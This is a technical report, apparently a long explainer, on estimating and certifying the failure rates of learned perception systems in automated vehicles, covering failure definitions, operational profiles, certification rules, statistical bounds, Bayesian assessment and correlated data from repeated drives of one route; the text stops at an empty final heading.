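# Rare Conditions and the Failure Rate of Learned Perception: What Repeated Drives of the Same Route Can Show

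## Failure rates, operating conditions and coverage

A learned perception system is software trained on recorded data to turn signals from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of a vehicle's surroundings. The description may list nearby objects with their positions and speeds, mark which part of an image is road, or give the vehicle's own position on a map. An automated vehicle uses this description to plan its steering and braking, so an error can cause a collision. Errors are hardest to study in rare conditions, such as heavy snow at night, because developers have few examples for training and testing.

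One response is to drive the same route repeatedly through the seasons and compare the system's errors in good and bad weather. People who build or approve vehicles usually want to go further and certify the system, which means showing, at a stated confidence, that its failure rate is below a stated limit wherever it is meant to work. Whether repeated drives can support such a claim, especially for a city or a winter that nobody has recorded, depends first on what counts as a failure and what the number of failures is divided by.

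### What counts as a failure

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines a perception task as a function from sensor input to correct output, such as from a camera image to the set of boxes around every car and pedestrian in it. The trained component is a second function that should approximate the first. A misperception is any frame (one image or lidar sweep, with its output) on which the two differ. Taken literally, this definition is too strict because no box ever matches perfectly, so somebody has to decide how large a difference counts as an error.

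Counting missed pedestrians requires several decisions. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) covers how far away an object may be and still count, how closely a detection must match it, how to treat people half hidden behind a truck, and whether a single missed frame matters. The tracking test of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, accepts a detection whose centre lies within 2 m of the real object's centre, ignores objects beyond 40 to 50 m depending on their type, and counts every missed frame. Hoss describes a case where the detector finds only the rear end of a truck. A rule based on box centres may then record two errors, a missed truck and a phantom one, although the rear end is the part that matters for the car behind. A detection counted as correct can also be dangerous if its speed is badly wrong.

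Other failures need their own thresholds. A wrong road boundary might count as a failure once its sideways error exceeds the room a vehicle has in its lane, and a position estimate once it is more than a stated distance from the true position. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) instead treats an error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planning software's decision, either by causing needless emergency braking or by preventing necessary braking. This definition is closer to what the public cares about, and it also means that the same detector can have different failure rates in different cars.

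### One missed pedestrian in five units

In a hypothetical drive, a car covers a 15 km route in half an hour and passes 40 pedestrians. Its camera records 10 frames a second. The detector misses one pedestrian for nine frames in a row and makes no other error.

| Unit | Number in the drive | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 18,000 | 1 in 2,000 (nine missed frames) |
| Encounter with a pedestrian | 40 | 1 in 40 |
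| Traversal (one complete recorded drive of the route) | 1 | 1 per traversal |
| Kilometre | 15 | 1 per 15 km |
| Hour | 0.5 | 2 per hour |

All five rates are correct, but changing circumstances affect them differently. If a traffic jam doubles the driving time, the hourly rate halves and the rate per kilometre doesn't change. If the car passes only four pedestrians on a winter evening and misses one, the rate per kilometre is the same as before, but the rate per encounter is ten times higher. Fewer people tend to be out walking in bad weather, so the rate per kilometre can stay the same even when the detector has become much worse.

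Real data show the same spread. Oboril and colleagues ran a lidar detector over 25,200 recorded frames, or 1.4 hours of driving, and found three safety-relevant misses lasting 17 frames in all. That is about one missed frame in 1,500, 12 missed frames an hour, or two missed objects an hour. (Their paper gives the 12 as errors per second, but its own numbers show that it is per hour.) They also point out that a frame count doesn't show how long each miss lasts. Over 1,000 frames, a single miss of 500 frames and a hundred misses of five frames each give the same rate, one half. At ten frames a second, the single miss lasts 50 seconds, while each of the hundred lasts half a second.

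Salay and colleagues calculated how much a failure rate can differ when counted per frame or per approach, for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Their detector missed the vehicle ahead in about 5% of frames. The tracker, a program that carries known objects across gaps in detection, drops an object only after nine consecutive misses, and braking must then lapse for another five frames before a crash becomes unavoidable. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames in an approach of at most 55. They put the chance of that at no more than about 1.2 in 100,000 approaches outside crowded scenes, after allowing for sampling error.

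The drop in the miss rate from 1 in 20 per frame to about 1 in 90,000 per approach depends entirely on the assumption that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that the assumption fails for unusual-looking cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. For those cars, the rate per approach could be nearly as high as the rate per frame.

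### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

Published comparisons of detectors mostly report average precision. Precision is the share of detections that are real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A detector attaches a confidence to each detection. Lowering the confidence it must reach raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision is the mean precision over the whole range of recall,

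AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR,

where P(R) is the precision at recall R. A vehicle in traffic runs at one setting, while the score blends many. The score also contains no hours or kilometres, and one cannot convert an average precision of 0.9 into a statement that the detector misses one pedestrian in ten.

It also gives a harmless miss the same weight as a fatal one. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, constructed a scene in which a vehicle approaches from the left on a collision course and the detector never finds it. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a single setting, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector found most other objects. A score weighted by time to collision and likely injury fell from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 frames. The researchers built the sensor model to produce these misses, so the scene shows that such a case is possible but not how common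 it is. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) argues that standard measures also neglect safety when scoring position errors, treating a box that fails to cover the near side of an obstacle much like any other misplaced box.

Most road pixels in an image lie within a few metres of the car, where they are easy to classify, so a single score can hide errors farther away. *Ithaca365* (Diaz-Ruiz, Xia and colleagues, 2022) therefore scored road within 30 m of the car separately from road beyond that distance. In sunshine, the model's road area overlapped the true one by 95.5% in the near range and 57.3% in the far range.

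### Conditions and how often they occur

In this report, a condition is a named state of the surroundings that may affect perception, such as falling snow at night. Researchers record conditions as labels on their data. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for example, relates a detector's errors to each image's weather, type of scene, time of day, brightness and contrast. The number of combinations grows quickly. The dataset behind *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) has 25, made up of four kinds of route in each of six states of weather and light, plus one addition. Labels can also be wrong. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) uses historical weather data to describe driving datasets and warns that these data come from meteorological models, which may not match the actual weather on the street.

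The operational domain (in industry, the "operational design domain") is the set of places and conditions in which the system is meant to work. The operational profile adds how often each condition occurs in actual use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes in passing that automated vehicles need these probabilities, and that a list of possible scenarios is not enough. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a real profile. Its driving data are 70% on dry roads, 25% on wet roads and 5% on snow or ice, and 84% by day, 9% at night and 7% at twilight. Multiplying 5% by 9% puts snowy nights at 0.45% of driving, but this assumes that snow and darkness are independent, which is unlikely because snow falls in the season with the longest nights.

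Coverage is the share of the operational profile made up of conditions with enough examples in the data. *SCOUT* (2025) instead defines it as the degree to which a dataset encompasses all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the domain, and does not mention how often each occurs. If every combination of conditions counts equally, a dataset with 24 of 25 combinations has 96% coverage, whether the missing one makes up a tenth or a thousandth of all driving. If combinations are weighted by the operational profile, coverage is 90% in the first case and 99.9% in the second. The weighted figure is better, though it can also give false confidence.

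### The failure rate as a weighted sum

The overall failure rate is the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's share multiplied by the failure rate in it:

λ = Σ q(c) × λ(c),

where q(c) is the share of condition c in the operational profile and λ(c) the failure rate in that condition. This is the law of total probability. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) has the same idea at its finest grain, with an integral over every possible input in place of a sum over conditions. The coarser version has a practical advantage: the shares need not come from the test drives. Salay and colleagues suggest weather bureaus as a source for rain and visibility. Shares and rates must use the same unit, however, and a share of hours does not go with a rate per encounter.

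An invented example shows what the sum does. Let snow make up 1% of encounters, with one failure in 1,000, and let everything else have one failure in 1,000,000. Then

λ = 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1.1 failures in 100,000 encounters. Snow supplies some 91% of them. A team that tested only in summer would have 99% coverage and would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of eleven. If the team then perfected the system for every condition except snow, the total would fall by just 9%.

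The same arithmetic can be misleading when there is little data on the rare condition. Salay and colleagues split their stopped-car case into crowded scenes, at most about 4% of the total, and all others. Crowded scenes supplied about 89% of the final bound, mostly because so few had been tested. Their measured miss rate was slightly lower than elsewhere, 4.5% against 5.2%. But the test data held only 67 crowded frames with a car ahead, so the allowance for sampling error raised the upper limit on their miss rate to 11%, and the requirement of 14 misses magnified the difference.

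### Three cases of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training or test data and those the system meets in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) sorts shifts by what changes mathematically: the mix of inputs (as when a model trained on daytime images is used at night), the set of labels, or the meaning of a label. For failure rates, it is more useful to ask which part of the weighted sum has changed.

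**Known conditions in new proportions.** If the invented system moved to a city where snow makes up 10% of encounters, its total failure rate would rise to about 10 in 100,000, roughly nine times higher, even though the software and the failure rate in each condition stayed the same. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, calls this subpopulation shift. It is the easier kind of shift to handle, because anyone who knows the new proportions can recalculate the total, and statisticians have methods for reweighting old test data to match them.

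**Conditions absent from the data.** Suppose freezing fog makes up 0.1% of encounters and no recording contains it. The sum gains a term with a known share and an unknown failure rate. If the system fails in every such encounter, the term adds 100 failures in 100,000, about ninety times the old total. If it fails as rarely as on a clear day, the term adds almost nothing. Test results from other conditions cannot show which is the case without a further assumption. A developer can exclude fog from the operational domain, but the vehicle must then recognise fog and stop driving in it.

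**The same condition in a new place.** Each condition's share of driving may still be right when its failure rate is wrong. Snow in a second city may lie on narrower streets, with ploughed banks hiding the kerb, and the system may fail there once in 200 encounters. With snow still at 1%, the total failure rate is then between four and five times the old one. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where other vehicles, the weather and the road layout all differ. *WILDS* groups this case with the previous one under "domain generalization", and the distinction does depend on how conditions are named. If "snow on narrow streets" counts as a separate condition, it is one that is absent from the data. The cases are worth separating because coverage looks complete in a new place when the log records only "snow" and the data contain plenty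 of it.

Driving one route repeatedly can separate the effect of weather from the effect of place. Comparing snowy recordings from one town with sunny recordings from another mixes the two, because the streets also differ. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues drove a 15 km loop 40 times over a year and a half, in sun, rain and snow and at night, so that they could compare the same junction in snow and in sunshine. Buildings, lanes and signs stay the same across these drives, although traffic and parked cars vary. The comparison can estimate how much worse a system does in snow on that loop, but it doesn't show how well that estimate applies to other streets.

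## What certification rules ask for, and how many trials that takes

A perception system can't be certified until someone sets a limit on its failure rate, and regulators have mostly left that choice to manufacturers. EU law gives one figure, but only as an example, and it covers deaths rather than perception errors. The other main rules and standards for automated vehicles call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A safety case usually needs failure rates, so the manufacturer still has to know how much testing supports a given rate.

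### Targets in law and in industry standards

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. A vehicle must be free of unreasonable safety risks when compared with similar transport services. The manufacturer defines the criteria for this, but according to a footnote, a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation (one death per 10 million hours) "could be considered", based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to the same result. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the text in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking, and did not change the footnote.

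The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) confirms in its guidance that the figure is an example. It cautions that the figure comes from aggregated accident data and does not reflect the performance of competent and careful drivers, which manufacturers must consider where data exist. An average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers is easier to beat. The JRC also says that it is not simple to break crash data down by the conditions of a particular operational domain. A manufacturer may not find, for example, the human death rate on snowy nights in one city to use as a limit there.

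Manufacturers can also narrow the claim by excluding a condition from the operational domain that the regulation requires them to declare. The regulation lists "no snow" as an example of an environmental restriction, so a company without winter data could seek approval for the other seasons.

The UN's rules contain no comparable figure. Its vehicle standards forum adopted the first worldwide regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system and keep monitoring vehicles once they are on the road (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the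 law firm Sidley, describes the January draft as built on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. According to the record of the forum's March meeting on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use.

UN News expected the UN rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but the secretary of the responsible working party told the news agency AFP to expect January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The forum passed identical rules under two international agreements, which may explain the different dates. GlobalAutoRegs lists the version for vehicle approval as number 185.

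Industry standards don't specify the number either. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) outlines how the main ones fit together. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor. Perception errors more typically fall under ISO 21448, which covers cases where nothing is broken but the design isn't good enough, such as a camera that cannot see far in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to components that use artificial intelligence. UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety claim.

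| Rule or standard | What the manufacturer must argue | Limit on failures |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk compared with similar transport | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as an example |
| UN Regulation 185 | No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as safe as a competent human's | No single figure |
| ISO 21448 | No unreasonable risk from weaknesses in the design | Manufacturer's choice |
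| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of the components that use artificial intelligence | Manufacturer's choice |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that stands up to scrutiny | Manufacturer's choice |

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials, such as encounters or kilometres, and fails in each with probability p. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

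(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 kilometres without a failure, the bound is therefore 0.003 failures per kilometre. A system that fails every 333 km on average would still have a 5% chance of producing that clean record. The 40 drives of the 15 km Ithaca loop add up to 600 km. If a system had no failures on any of them, the bound would still be one failure per 200 km, and allowing for the similarity between drives would make it weaker.

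The bound also shows that a single pass/fail test reveals little about how often a vehicle fails. The EU regulation requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a clearly visible pedestrian who walks across its path. The exact formula gives a bound of 95% after one successful run and 26% after ten. Such tests can expose a badly designed vehicle, but they can't distinguish one that fails once in 100 runs from one that fails once in a million.

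For the EU's example of one death in 10 million hours, the formula requires about 30 million hours of driving without a death. One vehicle driving day and night would take around 3,400 years to drive that long. Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer can register up to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. If all 1,500 drove ten hours a day, they would reach 30 million hours in five and a half years.

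The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a test without failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the system meets the limit, which also depends on how likely the system was to meet the limit before testing.

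A test like this also rejects many good systems. A system with half the permitted failure rate would fail 1.5 times on average in a test of this length, and would finish without a failure only 22% of the time. A system with a tenth of the permitted rate would pass 74% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, a system's failure rate has to be about 1/58 of the limit.

### What one failure costs

If the system fails once, the calculation uses the chance of at most one failure:

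(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

For large n, the solution is p ≈ 4.74/n, so one failure raises the bound by 58% for the same number of trials. The tester would need 58% more trials to keep the original bound.

| Failures in the test | Bound at 95% confidence | Hours needed for a limit of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63 million |

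These figures assume that the tester fixes the length of the test in advance. A company that plans for 30 million hours, has one failure and then extends the test to 47 million hours gets a second chance to pass. A system exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Statisticians can correct for this if the company plans the possible extension before testing starts.

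A company that observes a fatal failure will usually change the software. Zhao and colleagues note that such a redesign could make the earlier data obsolete, because the data describe the old software.

### The argument from 275 million miles

Software engineers knew of this problem well before companies tested automated cars on public roads. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing could not establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software because it would take far too long. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a program has run for a certain time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a one-half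 chance of running for the same time again without failing. A year without failure is therefore weak evidence for a claim about the next thousand years.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the argument to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance an automated fleet would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

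The figure assumes that each mile carries the same probability of a death, independently of the others, and that the software and the mix of roads and weather don't change during the test. The comparison is with the average driver, not a competent one. Any death during the test raises the number of miles required. So does trying to show that the cars are better than people by a modest margin. In the RAND calculation, showing a 20% improvement takes about 5 billion miles.

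For rare conditions, the most serious problem is the assumption that all miles are equivalent. If 1% of the 275 million miles were in snow, the fleet would have driven 2.75 million snowy miles, and the zero-failure bound for snow alone would be 1.09 deaths per million miles, a hundred times the limit for all miles combined. The fleet could be far more dangerous in snow than human drivers are and still meet the overall target. If all the miles were in Arizona, the calculation would still give 275 million, but those miles would provide no information about snow.

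Testing can still be useful for perception. If the vehicle has other ways of avoiding a collision, nobody needs to show that its detector misses a pedestrian less than once in 100 million miles. The number of trials becomes manageable when the limit applies to a more frequent event. For a limit of one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, 30,000 independent encounters without a miss are enough.

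### Splitting the target between sensors

The JRC describes a way to assess a rare error by testing for more frequent ones. If a dangerous error happens only when several weaknesses occur at the same moment, and these are sufficiently independent, the manufacturer can divide the overall limit into a less strict limit for each weakness and test each one. Suppose a collision requires both the camera and the radar to miss a pedestrian, and each does so in one of 10,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. Testing the sensors separately takes about 30,000 failure-free encounters for each, whereas testing them together would take 300 million.

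The reduction depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which is most likely to be wrong in rare conditions. In the same example, if all the misses occur in snow and snow makes up 1% of encounters, each sensor still misses one pedestrian in 10,000 overall, but it misses one in 100 in snow. Even if the two sensors fail independently of each other within snow, both miss the same person in one of every 10,000 snowy encounters, or one in a million encounters overall. That is a hundred times the rate given by the first calculation.

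Butler and Finelli had objected to the same step in software. Engineers hoped that several programs written by separate teams would rarely fail together, and so could check one another. But confirming that joint failures are as rare as independence implies requires observing enough operation to see them, which brings back the amount of testing the method was meant to avoid. The JRC's guidance asks manufacturers to establish independence from the system's architecture, but the architecture alone can't establish that two sensors fail independently when they operate in the same snowfall.

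### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculations so far leave out what was known before the test, which Bayesian statistics can include. An assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate (the prior distribution) and then revises those probabilities using the test results. However, hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution. Engineers may have good reasons to be 90% confident that a design meets its target, but no reasons for any particular spread of probability above and below that target. After a test with few or no failures, that arbitrary spread can determine the conclusion.

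*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method that avoids the arbitrary part. The example below is also about deaths per mile.

1. **The assessor states only partial beliefs.** In the example, these are 90% confidence, before any road testing, that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human one, and certainty that no car can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines can fail at speed.
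2. **The method finds the worst prior that fits these beliefs.** Infinitely many distributions do. The worst is the one that leaves the assessor with the least confidence after the test. For a test without deaths, it has just two points. The 90% sits exactly at the target, because this is the least favourable rate that still meets it. The other 10% sits just above the human rate, where a car would be unacceptable but most likely to get through the test without a death.
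3. **Bayes' theorem gives the lowest confidence that the evidence supports.** With e for the target, p for the human rate and n for the miles driven, this is

confidence = 0.9(1 − e)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − e)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ].

At 95% confidence, solving for n gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. Any other prior consistent with the same beliefs would give at least as much confidence after the same drive.

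The saving depends on the starting belief. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence that the car meets the target needs 476 million miles, compared with 275 million in the classical calculation. The two methods require the same mileage when the starting confidence is just under one half. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no miles. In the example with 69 million miles, the road test only raises confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver from 90% to 95%, so most of the final confidence comes from whatever justified the initial 90%.

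According to Zhao and colleagues, the evidence can include simulation and verification of safety subsystems, such as a simple program that brings the car to a stop. Ideally, assessors would start with the proportion of similar systems that, after passing similar checks, proved as safe as claimed, then reduce that figure somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. The argument is strongest for subsystems simple enough to verify without machine learning. It is weaker for perception, because engineers cannot yet prove a learned detector correct, and a safety subsystem that has to notice a pedestrian in snow needs its own detector.

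With these beliefs, the method never supports a claim of a failure rate below the original target, however many miles are driven, because the assessor has given no grounds for believing in a lower rate. For modest requirements, though, it can require fewer miles than the classical calculation. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles, a target of one in 10,000 and 90% starting confidence, it requires fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 in the classical calculation.

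### After a death, the floor matters

A single death changes the worst prior. Until a death occurs, good cars only just meet the target under the worst prior. After one death, the worst prior puts them at the floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost never have killed anyone, so under this prior the death is strong evidence that the tested car is not a good one.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles this takes for a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles. After one death, an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion miles, the same as the 4.74/n bound. The conservative method, which starts from 90% confidence, requires 3.88 billion.

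Much of the difference comes from the floor, which had almost no effect before the first failure. In their formula, raising the floor from one death in 10¹⁵ miles to one in 10¹² would reduce the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles. Assessors who treat the floor as a technicality may therefore find that the outcome depends on it after the first failure.

### Carrying confidence to another city

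The same paper examines how far a car that has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death must drive in city B before an assessor can be 95% confident that it is as safe as a human driver there. A similar question arises for a season or place that has not yet been recorded.

| Confidence that B is no more dangerous for the car than A | Further miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
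| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles because the worst prior puts all of it on the case where the car is almost perfect in A and just over the limit in B. Clean miles in A are not evidence against this case, since a nearly perfect car would produce them too, so only driving in B can reduce the doubt.

At 80%, the requirement is higher than the 69 million miles it took to approve the car in A from scratch. Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox. The assessor had 90% confidence in the design target in A, but in B has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A.

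More clean driving in A at first lowers the requirement in B, but eventually raises it without limit. The requirement falls at first because a clean record makes it less likely that the car is generally unsafe. After a very long clean record, the remaining doubt shifts towards the possibility that the car is exceptionally safe in A for reasons that don't apply in B. A company therefore can't make up for a lack of winter driving by adding summer miles. It needs either tests in winter or evidence that winter resembles summer for its system.

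These results are deliberately pessimistic, and a real assessor may know more than the two beliefs they are based on. If there were evidence on how far apart the failure rates in A and B could be, the worst-case prior would be less extreme. The assessor would still have to justify the claim that the two places are similar, and the record from A alone can't do that.

### Logs that mix missed hazards with false alarms

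All these methods start from a count of failures, so it matters which kinds of failure are counted. Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor that watches the main driving software and repeatedly decides whether to let it continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by missing a hazard or by intervening for no reason. Many logs record only that an error occurred, not which type it was.

The errors can be hard to sort. If the monitor let the car continue, what happened next usually shows whether that was right. If it braked and no crash followed, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Telling which requires reconstructing what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation, and the answer depends on the simulation model.

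An assessor who counts every error in an unsorted log as a failure may underestimate the risk, even with conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose, as an invented example, that a good monitor makes one error in 10,000 decisions, and only one in 100 of its errors is a missed hazard. A bad monitor makes one error in 1,000 decisions, and half of its errors are missed hazards. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor being assessed is good. That monitor then makes 5,000 decisions, one of which is an error.

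| What the log shows about the error | Confidence that the monitor is good |
|---|---|
| Type unknown | 98.8% |
| False alarm | 99.4% |
| Missed hazard | 62% |

The figure for the unknown type is a weighted average of the two below it. It is close to the figure for a false alarm because, given the assessor's beliefs, most single errors would be false alarms. If this error was in fact a missed hazard, an assessor using the unsorted log will be far too confident, even though every error was counted as a failure.

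Salako and Muhammad prove that the worst-case method has the same problem. It guarantees the most pessimistic result for a given set of data, but not for more detailed data. The missing labels make no difference when there are no failures, but they can make a very large one after a failure. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows the type of error needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to recover the earlier confidence, while one who doesn't know it appears to need roughly a thousandth as many.

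The outcome can be even worse if the assessor sets a minimum for the total error rate but not for each type of error. The assessor's beliefs then allow for a good monitor that never misses a hazard. A single missed hazard rules that monitor out, so worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no amount of later success restores it. The assessor can prevent this with evidence that even good detectors occasionally make each kind of error. The researchers cite tests of pedestrian detectors in which even the best systems missed people and raised false alarms.

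When a log is unsorted, Salako and Muhammad calculate the worst-case confidence for every possible division of the errors and take the lowest. Two errors, for example, could be two missed hazards, two false alarms, or one of each. This is safe, but the assessor can lose most of the confidence that a sorted log would have supported. Salako and Muhammad base their decision counts on illustrative targets and do not convert them into risk per hour or per mile. They also assume that the labels in a sorted log are correct.

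## Why repeated drives of one route count as few trials

The calculations so far assume independent trials, and frames from repeated drives aren't independent. All the frames of one drive share the same weather, light, traffic and sensor condition, such as a dirty lens. If low sun blinds the camera in one frame, it will probably blind it in the next. Separate drives can have different weather, but on one route they pass the same junctions and trees, so a detector that works well at those places will do so every time. A test with thousands of frames may therefore contain only a few dozen independent trials, or just one, depending on the claim being tested.

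### The design effect

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview everyone in a household instead of choosing people one by one. They allow for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For recorded drives, m is the number of frames from each drive, and ρ is the correlation between failures in any two frames from the same drive. If ρ is 0, failures are no more correlated within a drive than between drives. If ρ is 1, either every frame of a drive fails or none does. Dividing the number of frames by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would estimate the failure rate equally well. The formula assumes that every drive supplies the same number of frames and that all pairs of frames within a drive are equally correlated.

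Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues labelled the objects in 7,000 images from their Ithaca recordings. If the images came in equal numbers from all 40 drives, m would be 175. The values of ρ below are illustrative. The last column treats the effective sample size as a count of independent trials, which is only approximately right.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% bound per frame after no failures |
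|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7,000 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 18.4 | 380 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 88 | 80 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 175 | 40 | 7.2% |

When a system fails only in one rare kind of weather, ρ is close to its failure rate in that weather. Suppose one system fails in 10% of frames on one drive in ten and never on the others, which gives a ρ of about 0.09. A second system fails in half of all frames on one drive in fifty and never on the others, which gives a ρ of about 0.5. Both fail in 1% of frames overall, but the same recordings give a much less precise estimate of the second system's failure rate because its failures are concentrated in fewer drives.

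Labelling more frames from the same drives hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of drives divided by ρ. The Ithaca team recorded more than 680,000 frames. If ρ is 0.1, labelling all of them would raise the effective sample size from 380 to just under 400, while adding ten more drives with 175 labelled images each would raise it to about 475.

The lidar test by Oboril and colleagues gives a measured correlation, though only between neighbouring frames. Their detector missed objects in 17 frames, spread over three misses. If each miss ran over consecutive frames, 14 of the 17 were followed by another missed frame, which puts the correlation between successive frames at about 0.82. If each frame depended only on the one before it, the correlation between frames two seconds apart would be only about 0.14, but the effect of shared weather can last for the whole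 drive. To estimate ρ for whole drives, a team has to compare failure rates between drives, and the estimate will be poor if only one or two drives took place in bad weather.

Spacing frames apart can remove short-lived dependence, but not dependence from conditions that last the whole drive, such as weather. To estimate how much test data an automated car needs, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, count one frame for every 1 to 10 m of driving. They reason that little correlation probably remains after 10 m, but describe the spacing as an ad hoc assumption. One frame every 10 m would give 60,000 frames from 40 drives of a 15 km route. If shared weather gave frames from the same drive a correlation ρ of 0.1, those 60,000 would be equivalent to only about 400 independent frames.

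### The unit depends on the claim

So far the drive has been the independent unit, which is appropriate for a claim about another day on the same route. A claim about another winter is different, because all the drives of one winter share that winter's snowfall, road salt and roadworks. The uncertainty of an estimated failure rate then has several parts:

variance ≈ V(winter)/W + V(drive)/D + V(frame)/N.

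Here W, D and N are the numbers of winters, drives and frames. The V values measure how much the failure rate varies between winters, between drives in the same winter, and between frames in the same drive. More frames reduce only the last term. With one winter of data, the first term stays at its full size no matter how many drives there are, and estimating it takes at least two winters. A claim about other roads needs another term, the variation between routes divided by the number of routes.

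The table applies the zero-failure bound to the Ithaca recordings, for an imaginary system that made no errors in any of them.

| Claim about | Independent unit | Number of units | 95% bound per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another frame from the same drive | Frame | 175 | 1.7% |
| Another day on this route | Drive | 40 | 7.2% |
| Another winter on this route | Winter | At most 2 | 78% |
| Another route | Route | 1 | 95% |

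The same arithmetic applies to a rare condition. If a team has made one drive in snow without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in snow is 95% per drive. To lower that bound to 1%, the team would need 299 snowy drives without a failure.

A large test set can come from only a few drives. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues tested road detection on 655 images for each of five kinds of weather. Their counts work out to 131 places, each seen on five drives in that weather. The 655 snow images therefore count as five trials for a claim about another snowy day, and a perfect result would leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate per drive. Comparing snow with sunshine at the same junctions also requires several snowy drives, because a single one could have been unusually easy.

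If snowy nights look much the same to a camera from one winter to the next, the drive is the right unit to count for a claim about another winter too. That assumption is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of snow and cameras, and one winter of recordings can't confirm it. A similar assumption is harder to defend for other roads, which differ in much more than their weather.

### When a clean record lowers confidence

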